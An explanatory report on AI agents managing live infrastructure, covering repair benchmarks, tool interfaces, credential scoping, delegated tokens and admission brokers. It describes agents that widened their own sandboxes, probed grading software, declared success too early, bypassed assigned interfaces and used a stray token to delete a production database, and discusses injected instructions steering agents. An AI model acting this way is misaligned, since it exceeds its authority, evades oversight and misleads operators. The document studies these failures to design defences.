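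Databases give the clearest comparison with people. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) set up 106 faults in live PostgreSQL databases and defined success as measurable recovery without breaking safety constraints. Agents diagnosed the fault in 32.7% of 848 automated runs, achieved recovery in 19.6% and did so safely in 12.4%, so more than a third of the recoveries were unsafe. The best automated system safely repaired 19 of the 106 faults (17.9%), while human database administrators safely repaired 99 (93.4%). The two specialist agents in the comparison used GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced.

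### What newer models improve

Incident-Arena includes some of the strongest models of autumn 2026 and older ones from the same companies. Each count in this table is a model's number of failures multiplied by the share in that class, and each failure appears only in the first class that fits it.

| Result over 300 trials | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
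| Made the complete fix | 48% | 74% | 59% | 70% |
| Passed both gates | 36% | 54% | 37% | 59% |
| Failed: changed an unpermitted setting | 64 | 32 | 21 | 11 |
| Failed: repair did not last | 49 | 38 | 53 | 23 |
| Failed: declared success too early | 56 | 51 | 53 | 34 |
| Failed: never finished | 35 | 21 | 10 | 40 |

The counts are approximate because Fu and colleagues' breakdown covers 1,948 failures, but their results for the two gates imply 1,861. They still suggest that the newer models got better at choosing the action and avoiding side effects. Both made the complete fix more often and changed unpermitted settings about half as often. Durability also improved, more for GPT-6 Astra than for Opus 5.5. Timing improved least. Opus 5.5 declared success too early almost as often as Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra ran out of time four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

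A newer model is not always much better. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, passed 39% of its trials, only two percentage points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Letting models reason for longer also made little difference. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the average cost more than doubled.

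The best configuration in Incident-Arena passed 64.3% of its trials, but its failures were spread unevenly across tasks. On a task in which messages become extremely slow, GPT-6 Astra failed all 15 attempts, while Opus 5.5 passed 13 of 15. If an agent fails in the same way every time it meets a particular fault, running it again won't help, and a high average pass rate is a poor guide to how it will handle that fault.

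Newer models also have plenty of room to improve at repairing databases. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 454 faults in live databases. The best, a simple agent running GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24, and most scored below 45. The score combines the database's performance after the repair with a language model's grade for the written report, so it isn't comparable with the 17.9% in DBA-Bench. Zhao and colleagues also selected faults that a reference agent had found difficult, which lowers the scores. They report no human score, so it is unclear how much of the gap with human administrators the newer models have closed.

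Some failures would remain even with a much better model. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes how Claude Code handled a series of real database incidents in a large technology company's message-dispatch system. Five of the incidents depended on how operations overlapped while the system was running, and in all five the agent lacked access to information it needed. Its wrong guesses were reasonable given what it could see, but it could test each one only by deploying another change to the live system.

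## Ways of connecting a model to infrastructure

The mistakes an agent can make depend on what its owners let it output. An agent that can run shell commands can make almost any mistake, while one that can only call a tool to restart one named service can make very few. The table sorts the common connections by what the model outputs. Many deployments combine several, but each row assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the target.

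| Connection | What the model emits | What software checks before the target's own checks | Who holds the credential | What the log shows | What the agent cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell with stored credentials | Any command or script | Usually nothing | The agent's machine, where the agent can read it | Commands, and the requests they sent | Only what the credential forbids |
| General API tool | One request: method, address and content | The request's form | The tool | Each request | Run local programs or read the credential |
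| Typed tools | A tool's name and arguments | Argument types and limits | The tool server | Each named operation and its arguments | Perform an operation that has no tool |
| Edit to configuration files | A change to a text file | Syntax, tests and often a reviewer's approval | The pipeline that applies the edit | The old and new text, the author and the approver | Change the target without leaving an edit to inspect |
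| Intent for a network controller | A goal, or a policy expressing it | The policy's grammar and conflicts with other policies | The controller | The goal and the resulting device rules | Write device rules directly |
| Gateway | A request in any of these forms | The caller, the content and sometimes the target's current state | The gateway | Requests, decisions and refusals | Use the credential for a request that the gateway refuses |

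### Shells and general API tools

A shell is a text interface for running programs. An agent with a shell on an engineer's machine can run kubectl, the standard Kubernetes command-line program, which finds the stored credential and sends the request to the API server. Usually nothing examines the command first.

Most of what agents do with a shell is harmless. In SREGym, Clark and colleagues found that 60–72% of tool calls were read-only kubectl commands, and that agents ran about 19–28 of these before first attempting a repair. A read-only credential would have been enough up to that point.

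In the node-drain example, once node-3 has crashed and Kubernetes has refused to evict the pod from node-1, an agent with a shell can delete the pod directly if its credential permits that. Kubernetes can log the request, but the log would show a valid deletion by an authorised account. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) lists this logging among several controls and notes that none was designed with agents in mind.

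Agents with shell access also work around obstacles. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026), which concerns shared high-performance computers, describes agents that disabled certificate checks, retried commands with administrator rights and widened their own sandboxes. Agents can leak credentials by typing them into commands, because shell histories and job logs often keep the full text. These records help investigators, but they can also expose the credentials to other users.

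*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 combinations of agent and model full administrator rights on test systems. A language model later reviewed 16,511 recorded commands and flagged 27, including destructive shortcuts and attempts to probe the grading software. That is about one flag per 600 commands, or one per 24 of the study's 648 scheduled attempts. A flagged command did not necessarily cause harm, and the reviewer may have missed some dangerous commands. The agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked but only 38.9% of checks on whether they had cleaned up.

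Blocking particular shell commands does little to limit an agent. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, point out that permitting curl, a common program for sending web requests, exposes a platform's whole API to the agent. If an administrator forbids curl, the agent can write a short script that does the same job. They conclude that administrators should apply control at the credential.

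A general API tool lets a model do most of what it could do through a shell, without giving it one. The model supplies the method, address and content of each request, and the tool adds the credential. Because the agent never sees the credential, it cannot leak it, but it can still send the API server a request to delete a pod.

### Typed tools

A typed tool performs one named operation and accepts only certain kinds of argument, such as a pod's name or a number within a set range. To restrict a shell, an administrator has to anticipate every harmful command, and many different commands can have the same effect. With typed tools, the administrator lists the operations to allow, and the agent cannot request any others. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) describes command-line tools as granting their full capability unless someone restricts them, and MCP servers as exposing only the operations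 their developers declare.

MCP does not itself limit tools to narrow tasks, since a server could offer a single tool that runs any command. A read-only mode hides or refuses the tools that make changes, but it does not change what the server's credential allows. If the server holds an administrator's credential, a bug in its code could still let a change through. Giving the server a read-only credential would prevent this.

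*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a Kubernetes repair system that limits the model to four typed actions. These add one copy of a service, give a service up to an extra tenth of a processor core, evict one pod, or roll back a recent release. The model returns one action as structured text and has no authority to change the cluster. A validator checks the action against fixed limits and a list of forbidden targets, and a separate controller carries it out. In the tests, every action also needed approval, but the researchers' software automatically approved anything that passed the validator.

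With these tools, the agent can request eviction of the pod on node-1. Just before acting, the controller checks the pod disruption budget and rejects the request because an eviction would leave too few copies. The agent cannot delete the pod instead, because no tool deletes pods.

The agent can still name the wrong pod. Suppose node-3 has recovered and the agent confuses node-1 with node-2. It requests a permitted action on a real pod, within the budget, so the controller evicts a healthy pod from a node that nobody wanted to drain. The tool's definition requires a pod, but only the diagnosis can determine which one. Software can sometimes supply the target instead. When ARBITER's models filled in the wrong namespace, the part of the cluster that holds a service, the controller discarded their answer and used the configured namespace.

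ARBITER has another guard against wrong targets. Users may notice slowness at the front of a website when the cause is a service behind it. If request records point to that service, the guard blocks the agent from adding copies or processor time anywhere else. Claude Sonnet acted on the right service in all five live runs, though the guard would have stopped it from scaling or resizing another. The guard does not cover evictions or rollbacks, and if the records are misleading, it will enforce the wrong target.

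The validator allowed 77 of 78 recorded model responses and refused one that asked for three extra copies. It also rejected all 11 deliberately bad inputs, including a request to delete a whole namespace. These results show that the limits work, but they don't show that the 77 actions were wise. In one test case, another busy workload on the same machine was slowing a pod down. ARBITER's fixed rules favoured giving the pod more processor time, which was permitted but would have left the other workload in place. Three Claude models chose to evict the pod instead, but only after the researchers added a missing description of eviction to the prompt.

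The way operations are presented to a model can affect its performance, even when the operations are identical. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, offered six models the same operations as either MCP tools or text commands. In a simulated household, the open model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands. In a simulated shop, it scored slightly higher with MCP (64.4) than with commands (59.5). Neither setting resembles a cloud, but an operator who replaces a shell with typed tools should test the agent again, because its performance may have changed along with its permissions.

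### Edits to configuration files

With infrastructure as code, the model proposes an edit to a file, and a pipeline (software that tests and applies accepted edits) holds the credential for the live system. According to *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026), a correct Terraform file must have valid syntax, match the provider's current definitions, refer consistently to other resources and comply with the organisation's policies. Software can check all four requirements, but a file that passes may still describe the wrong change. For example, changing a virtual machine from "standard" to "spot" would probably pass, but it destroys the running machine.

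A drain doesn't fit well in such a file, because it is a temporary step and the file describes a lasting state. The agent would more likely edit the operating system version recorded for node-1 and let the pipeline move the pods and replace the node. The agent could no longer delete a pod to speed things up, since it would not be choosing the steps, but it could still change the version for all three nodes by mistake. Node-3 might also crash while the edit waits an hour for review, and the edit would not reflect that. The pipeline therefore has to check the cluster's health when it applies the edit, regardless of what the agent found earlier. Many pipelines can also show the planned operations in advance.

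Direct commands can conflict with files here too. If an agent repairs a firewall by command but leaves the old rule in the file, the next pipeline run may undo the repair.

### Comparisons between interfaces

In 2025, Yang and colleagues compared four interfaces by having agents manage virtual machines on Azure. The agents used GPT-4o or a version of GPT-4 tuned for Azure, both long out of date.

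| Interface | Creating machines | Updating them | Monitoring them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software library | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Command line | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Terraform files | 100% | 33% | 40% |
| Web console | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The success rates are based on only three creation tasks, three update tasks and five monitoring tasks, so one task could move a rate by 20 to 33 percentage points. The differences in effort are more convincing, with creating machines taking an average of 46 steps through the web console and 1.6 through the command line. The Terraform agent struggled with updates partly because the record of existing resources did not fit in the model's context window. Newer models have larger context windows.

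Bechard and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026, with 729 tasks and four newer models, though on business platforms rather than clouds. Agents with ready-made sets of mostly narrow MCP tools completed 33–39% of tasks, depending on the model. Agents with a web browser completed 69–80%, and agents with a terminal 73–79%. When the researchers gave two of the models one general API tool instead of a terminal, those models completed 74–79%. The terminal's advantage over the MCP tools therefore came mostly from its unrestricted access to the API.

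Many failures happened because the MCP agents lacked the necessary tools. On ServiceNow, a platform for managing IT services, 210 of the 330 tasks needed an operation that the tool set lacked. When the researchers counted only tasks that every interface could in principle handle, the MCP agents' success rate rose to 52–60%, still well below the terminal agents' 73–79%. Some tools let the agent set only a few of the fields that the API accepts.

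These results show how much less work agents complete with narrow tools, but not how much damage those tools prevent. A missing tool for deleting databases would count as a failure in this kind of test, even though an operator might have left it out on purpose. The graders also checked only that the requested change existed, not that everything else had stayed the same. Still, the difference in completed work helps explain why developers keep giving agents shells. An operator who wants narrow tools will have to build ones that cover the agent's actual work.

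### From stated intent to device rules

In intent-based networking, an operator states a goal, such as letting engineering computers reach a project's file server during business hours, and software works out the device settings.

1. A model turns the sentence into a policy with a subject (engineering computers), an action (allow), an object (the file server) and a condition (business hours).
2. A checker compares the policy with the organisation's existing security policies.
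3. A controller turns the accepted policy into device settings, such as lists of network addresses that may communicate.

Each step can lose part of the meaning. The operator may not have meant "engineering" to include contractors. The checker may have no record that one of the computers belongs to a restricted group. The finished address list may become wrong when someone changes teams, unless the controller updates it. Devices will enforce the list even if it is wrong.

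*NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) tested models on both translation and checking. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 0.86 for translation according to the paper's results table, but 0.67 according to its text. The score measures how many words a policy shares with a reference answer, so an otherwise correct ten-word policy with "deny" in place of "allow" would still score 0.9.

The models did worse at checking policies for conflicts. Given the policies and a description of the network, they missed 32–58% of conflicts, while an older statistical classifier missed 6%. (The paper's abstract gives 35–48% for fine-tuned models, but the table gives 57%, and a later passage attributes 35–48% to older methods.) However, the classifier's accuracy fell sharply when requests mentioned unfamiliar services. The models often missed conflicts that depended on facts outside the two policies. For example,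 a policy blocking the dormitories and another allowing a particular computer conflict only if that computer is in a dormitory.

NetInspector places a software layer between the model and records of the network's layout, groups, access rules and bandwidth limits. The model can consult these records through six typed queries, for example to list a group's members or find the path between two computers. It must make at least one query before giving a verdict, and none of the queries changes the network.

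This table compares NetInspector with a simple prompt. The percentages are shares of the benchmark's 437 conflicts.

| Model | Missed, simple prompt | Missed, NetInspector | False alarms, simple prompt | False alarms, NetInspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 172 (39%) | 19 (4%) | 57 | 29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 133 (30%) | 53 (12%) | 5 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 146 (33%) | 66 (15%) | 11 | 56 |
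| Qwen3-8B | 131 (30%) | 84 (19%) | 83 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72 (16%) | 116 (27%) | 573 | 83 |

Only Haiku's result is close to the paper's headline miss rate of about 3%. Gemini missed more conflicts with NetInspector than with the simple prompt, probably because it had reported conflicts so often with the simple prompt that it caught many by chance.

Zhang and colleagues also tested prompts that contained the raw network records and step-by-step guidance but not the typed queries. For the four models that improved, this accounted for most or all of the drop in missed conflicts. Haiku's misses fell from 172 to 23, and with the typed queries they fell only slightly further, to 19. The queries did more to prevent false alarms, in which a model reports a conflict that doesn't exist. These fell for all five models, including from 144 to 29 for Haiku.

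Two of NetInspector's design choices are doubtful. To save time, a filter skips any existing policy that shares no named group, computer or service with the new one. This cuts the number of checks by about 90%, and comparing a request with 100 policies then takes 22 to 107 seconds, depending on the model. But a policy that names the dormitories and one that names a single computer in them may share no name, so the filter as described could discard the conflicts that models find hardest. The prompt also treats a guarantee of 40 megabits per second and a cap of 60 as a conflict on a 100-megabit link, though a cap reserves no bandwidth and the link could support both.

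NetInspector still relies on a language model for its final verdict, rather than on ordinary software that checks policy. Zhang and colleagues assume an honest operator, leave prompt injection out of scope, and expect more misses on real networks than on their synthetic benchmark.

### Gateways and complete mediation

A gateway receives the agent's request, checks it, adds the credential and forwards it. Bechard and colleagues recommend this arrangement, though in their tests the agent could read the credentials. A gateway shared by several agents can also detect conflicts that no single agent could detect alone.

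*Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agent A is told to delete a virtual machine permanently, while agent B is told to delete the same machine and create a replacement. B deletes the machine first, so A's request fails and A keeps retrying. When B creates the replacement, A deletes that too. The cloud provider sees only a series of valid requests.

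CloudWeaver intercepts requests from every agent and compares them with a shared record of resources and unfinished operations. If two requests conflict, it can hold or reject one and tell the agent that sent it what the other agent is trying to do. In a small Azure trial with six operations, running each as soon as it was ready took 18.3 seconds, but Azure rejected one. Running them one at a time took 33.0 seconds. CloudWeaver completed all six in 25.6 seconds by delaying only the operation that would have conflicted.

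A gateway or typed tool protects the target only if the agent cannot bypass it. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, meaning that every request that could affect the target must pass the check. Bilal and colleagues include it in their definition of an agent's autonomy, which specifies the agent's tools for reading and for making changes, and the gates it cannot bypass.

The hosting company Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume if they made it in the dashboard, but deletions made through its API took effect at once. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes how a customer's agent, while working on an unrelated problem, found a Railway access token on the customer's machine. The agent used the token to call the API directly and deleted the storage volume of a production database. Railway later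 recovered the data.

Railway also offers an MCP server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The server can limit the requests that pass through it, but an agent that finds another token on the machine can bypass it. Even an agent that uses the server may choose the wrong project from those its owner has authorised. Abdelwahab's claim that this design makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

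Agents can bypass their assigned interface without malicious intent. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compared MCP and command-line tools on a software task, found that agents frequently ignored the interface they were given. Agents can also find a workaround within an approved set of tools. On 12 ServiceNow tasks in Bechard and colleagues' study, no tool could reach the necessary data, so the agent used a tool for creating scripts to run its own code on the server. An administrator who approves a tool that runs code is therefore in effect approving everything that code can do.

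An operator can close these routes by removing other credentials from the agent's machine, blocking its network access to everything except the gateway, and setting the target to refuse changes from any other account the agent could use. Checks built into the target are harder to avoid because they apply however the request arrives. After the deletion, Railway added the 48-hour delay to its API, so a request made with a stray token no longer bypasses it.

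## Credentials and the scope of an agent's authority

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could do so because a file on the company's machine held a token with far more authority than the agent's task needed. PocketOS, a Railway customer, makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports founder Jer Crane's account. In April 2026, PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, for routine work in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing). The agent was trying to fix a mismatched credential when it deleted the production volume. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

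Railway offers four kinds of access, which Abdelwahab lists from broadest to narrowest. An account token covers the user's whole account, across every workspace they belong to. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or a single environment within it. The fourth, OAuth, is a standard that lets an outside application act for a user with only the permissions the user has granted. PocketOS's token was an account token. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

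A token limited to the staging environment should have stopped the deletion, because the volume belonged to production, but a workspace token probably would not have. As Abdelwahab describes them, the three kinds of token restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows, so a token for deploying software to production could apparently also delete production's storage.

The API call had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and Crane's first post reported that they were gone too, but Railway recovered all the data. Railway also keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster. Since then, it has delayed deleting both volumes and backups.

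When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, called this explanation revealing. The agent may well have guessed, but a model asked why it did something generates a plausible answer from the text in its context, and that answer may not match what caused the action. The request itself, the token's scope and the missing delay are better evidence, and they are enough to explain how a mistake in staging reached production.

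### The Cost Explorer outage

An outage at Amazon led to a public argument over whether permissions or the agent were to blame. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. It said engineers had let AWS's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

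Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, not AI, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both accounts without endorsing either.

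Both accounts can be largely true. The role explains why AWS's systems accepted the deletion, but not why anyone requested it. A narrower role would have blocked the request, but so would a decision to repair the environment in place have avoided the deletion, even with the same role. If the Financial Times is right about what Kiro did, the outage required both the broad role and the agent's choice, and Amazon did not address that choice in its published reply. Amazon said it had no evidence that AI tools make more mistakes, but it gave no error rates for AI tools or for people.

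The permissions also resulted partly from a decision about AI. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers running them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require for such changes. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, a much broader change than correcting one role.

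The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said the incident had not affected a customer-facing service, and later that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident affected only internal systems, but they provide little detail from which to draw lessons.

### A separate identity and a narrow role

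When an agent uses an engineer's credential, its actions and the engineer's look the same in the logs. *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. An administrator can then revoke the agent's access without locking out the engineer. The post also warns against running an agent under a user's local account, which lets the agent impersonate the user.

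A separate identity does little good if it has an administrator's permissions. Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the authority its present task needs. In role-based access control, an administrator lists the permitted actions in a role and then assigns the role to an account. For the agent that has to drain node-1, a Kubernetes role could look like this:

```yaml
kind: ClusterRole
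apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
metadata:
  name: drain-node-1
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["nodes"]
  resourceNames: ["node-1"]
  verbs: ["get", "patch"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/eviction"]
  verbs: ["create"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["daemonsets"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

The "patch" permission on node-1 lets the agent close the node to new pods, and the "create" permission on "pods/eviction" lets it request evictions. The drain command needs the last rule because it treats pods that run on every node differently from other pods.

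| Request | Result under this role |
|---|---|
| Close node-1 to new pods | Allowed |
| Evict a pod from node-1 | Allowed if the disruption budget permits |
| Delete that pod directly | Refused |
| Remove the disruption budget | Refused |
| Reduce the service to no copies | Refused |
| Read the cluster's stored secrets | Refused |
| Give itself another role | Refused |
| Close node-2 | Refused |
| Evict a pod from node-2 | Allowed, although the task does not need it |

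The role is still too broad. Kubernetes roles can list pods by name but can't select them by node, and pod names change too often to list in advance. More seriously, "patch" permission covers the whole record for node-1, not just the setting that stops new pods from being scheduled there. The agent could add a NoExecute taint, a marker that makes a controller delete the node's pods without checking the disruption budget. Preventing this requires an admission rule that inspects the content of the change. The role also has no expiry date, so somebody has to remove it after the drain.

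### The confused deputy

An agent can stay within its role and still use its authority on behalf of the wrong person. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes this problem in a compiler on a shared computer. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in the system directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the computer's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user had no permission to write there, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

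The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own role, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. Under this scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

An agent that reads a planted instruction in a log is in a similar position. Whoever wrote the log line cannot delete a storage volume, but the agent may be able to, and the cloud checks only the agent's permissions. Capabilities help less here because Hardy's compiler took a file name from the user and passed it on, whereas an agent reads everything together and chooses the target itself. If the agent has permission to evict any pod in the cluster, an injected sentence can steer it to the wrong pod without any forged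 permission. The agent's permissions at that moment set the limit on the damage.

### Delegated tokens

Delegation lets an agent act for a particular person with part of that person's authority. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to drain node-1, and the agent hands the job of reading logs to a second agent. The process, known as token exchange, could run as follows:

1. The engineer signs in and receives a token that represents the engineer.
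2. The first agent presents that token, along with proof of its own identity, to a token service. It gets back a new token that names both the engineer and the agent, covers only the drain and expires in ten minutes.
3. The first agent exchanges its token for another that lets the second agent read the logs of one service.
4. A gateway in front of the cluster checks each request against the token that comes with it, and the log records the whole chain back to the engineer.

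Each exchange should only narrow the authority. Either the token service or the token's design can enforce this. Macaroons are tokens designed this way. Any holder can add a restriction, which replaces the token's signature with a new one calculated from the old. A recipient of the restricted token cannot recover the earlier signature, and so cannot remove the restriction.

A short lifetime limits how long a leaked token is useful. Most tokens, including PocketOS's, are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A token can instead be bound to its holder. In one method, the token identifies a public key and the holder signs each request with the matching private key, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it. An agent that found both the token and the key on the same disk could still use them. Revocation cancels a token before it expires, but only if notice of the cancellation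 reaches the system that accepts the token, and many systems accept any correctly signed token until it expires.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) checked three common agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, for eight properties, including narrowing, holder binding, revocation and enforcement outside the model. They found that none of the frameworks provides any of the eight by default. They ran only LangGraph, with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of the other two. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, so the finding is mainly a warning to developers who assume somebody else has handled permissions.

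They also built a broker of about 160 lines that combines these methods. It resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A compromised sub-agent with a broad bearer token could perform all 8,100 actions in a synthetic environment, but with the broker it could perform 1.5 on average. As they expected, one further attack succeeded, in which an attacker who could impersonate the sub-agent used its stolen token.

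These results confirm that the code works, but the comparison exaggerates its benefit. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells such controls, designed the undefended system without any, and the figure of 1.5 is the size of the tasks they delegated. They also claim to block the confused deputy, which they define as an authorised agent using its authority for a purpose nobody intended. However, a broker that checks authority can stop such an agent only when the attacker's request falls outside the delegated task. If the task is to evict pods, the broker cannot distinguish evictions prompted by a planted instruction from legitimate ones.

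### MCP's authorisation rules

MCP covers part of this chain. Authorisation is optional in MCP, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how it should work between a client and a remote server. The client first sends a request without a token and receives a 401 response indicating where to get one and, usually, which scopes are needed. The client then opens a browser window where the user can approve the request, and collects a token. When requesting the token, the client must name the server it is for, and the server must reject any token not issued for it.

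That last rule stops a malicious server from taking a token it receives and using it at another server. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the July 2026 revision as drawing on such failures and on confused-deputy problems. The protection depends on the service that issues the tokens, and Model Context Protocol notes that not every such service can bind a token to one server. The rule also doesn't bind a token to its holder, so a thief can still use a stolen token at the server it was meant for.

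If a token lacks the scope for an operation, the server returns a 403 that lists the missing scopes, and the client can request a new token. The specification recommends that the client request the missing scopes along with all those it requested before, so that it keeps the access it still needs. An agent's authority can therefore build up over a session. If it starts by reading logs, then restarts a service and later edits a network rule, it may end up holding a token for all three. The specification also recommends requesting only the necessary scopes, but this procedure has no step for giving up a scope the agent no longer needs.

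These rules do not cover two important credentials. Local servers, which run on the same machine as the agent, should take their credentials "from the environment", in practice often a variable or file that an agent with a shell could also read. A remote server must not pass the client's token on to the systems behind it, so a server that manages a Kubernetes cluster needs a separate credential for the cluster. The specification does not limit what that credential can do. If it belongs to an administrator, the server acts with an administrator's authority for every client that connects to it.

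### Keeping the credential away from the agent

In a stricter design, the agent never holds a credential that can change production. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, describe a service that decides whether to admit a proposed action, and He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe the component that then carries it out. Applied to the node drain, the two would work like this:

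1. The agent, whose own account can only read and submit proposals, proposes evicting a pod from node-1.
2. The admission service turns the proposal into a precise record of the operation, target and parameters, and attaches a digital fingerprint of the evidence, such as the state of the three nodes.
3. It estimates how much harm the action could do and chooses the checks to match. In He and Yu's examples, restarting a stateless service needs only a policy check, while a rollback also needs votes from several automated reviewers. A firewall change needs human approval as well, and no agent may delete audit logs.
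4. If the action passes, the service signs a certificate for that action alone, with an expiry time.
5. The broker verifies the signature and confirms that the request matches the certificate, that nobody has used or revoked the certificate, and that the cluster still resembles the evidence.
6. The broker obtains a short-lived credential, sends the eviction request itself and records the result.

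If node-3 crashed after step 4 and the evidence included node-3, the broker should refuse the eviction. To cancel certificates in bulk, an operator raises a shared counter, and the broker rejects every certificate with a lower value. In He and Yu's tests, the cancellation took 2.6 seconds on average to reach the broker, and never more than 5.2.

The platform determines how narrow the final credential can be. On AWS, the broker can restrict it to one operation on one firewall, but restricting the port number requires a separate proxy, and the credential must last at least 15 minutes. On Kubernetes, the token has its account's role, so an operator still has to write a role like the one above. He and Yu report using 60-second Kubernetes tokens, which appears to conflict with Kubernetes' usual ten-minute minimum.

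They tested the broker against live AWS and Kubernetes services. It added a median of 28 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 137 to an AWS firewall change, mostly from rechecking the target's state and obtaining the credential. (The paper's text gives 105 milliseconds for obtaining an AWS credential, but its tables give 47, and only the lower figure fits the total.) Dantuluri and Sundi's broker took less than 3 microseconds to decide, but it ran on a laptop without contacting a cloud. Neither delay matters during an outage that lasts minutes.

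The broker also rejected all nine sets of 1,000 faulty requests, which included reused certificates, altered parameters and a target that had changed since admission. He and Yu had designed the broker to catch these faults, so the result tests the implementation but doesn't estimate how the broker would fare against an inventive agent. Under the strictest setting, any change to the target, even an edit to its description, invalidated a certificate, and the broker rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated busy system for this reason.

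The evidence for the admission service is weaker. He and Yu ran 500 labelled proposals through it five times on a single workstation, with simulated targets. It chose the same set of checks as human experts 96.8% of the time and sent 68.2% fewer actions to a person than a system that asks for approval of every action. It also admitted unsafe actions in 0.4% of cases. If that is a share of all 2,500 attempts, it admitted ten unsafe actions, possibly the same two proposals in each of the five runs. The broker would have executed them, because it verifies that an action was admitted but doesn't judge whether it is safe.

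Like any gateway, the broker protects the target only if the target rejects changes from any other source, apart from a few emergency accounts. But when all agent changes go through one broker, an outage blocks them all, possibly during an incident.

### When the task is not known in advance

Draining a node requires a short, predictable list of permissions, but when an agent is asked to find out why a site is slow and fix it, nobody knows which permissions it will need until it has investigated. The repair might be a restart, a rollback, or a change to a network route or database setting. An operator who grants only the likely permissions will sometimes block the right repair, as happened when AWS's agent correctly planned to restore a firewall rule but was not allowed to. An operator who grants every permission that might be useful gives the agent a credential almost as broad as PocketOS's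 account token.

NIST has asked for public comment on how to control AI agents' authority but has not yet published an answer. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper released in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how to connect its identity to the person who approved the action. They proposed a project to demonstrate answers inside companies, including for agents that deploy software, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

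The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). By November, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had posted a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was still planning the demonstration. Companies can fix the simpler problems before then. The two NIST staff members point out that tightly scoped tokens restricted to one service are already available, but many organisations instead leave long-lived keys in configuration files and logs.

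One partial answer is to start every investigation with read access and grant one specific change once there is a diagnosis. The operator then judges a single repair instead of guessing in advance which repairs might be needed. But the request for more authority comes from the agent, and it may rest on a wrong diagnosis or on text that an attacker planted. Separate grants can also add up to authority that no one would have approved as a whole. He and Yu give the example of an agent that opens a firewall, rotates database passwords, rolls back a release and exports logs during one incident. Each step might look reasonable, but together they could expose a private service and leak personal data.

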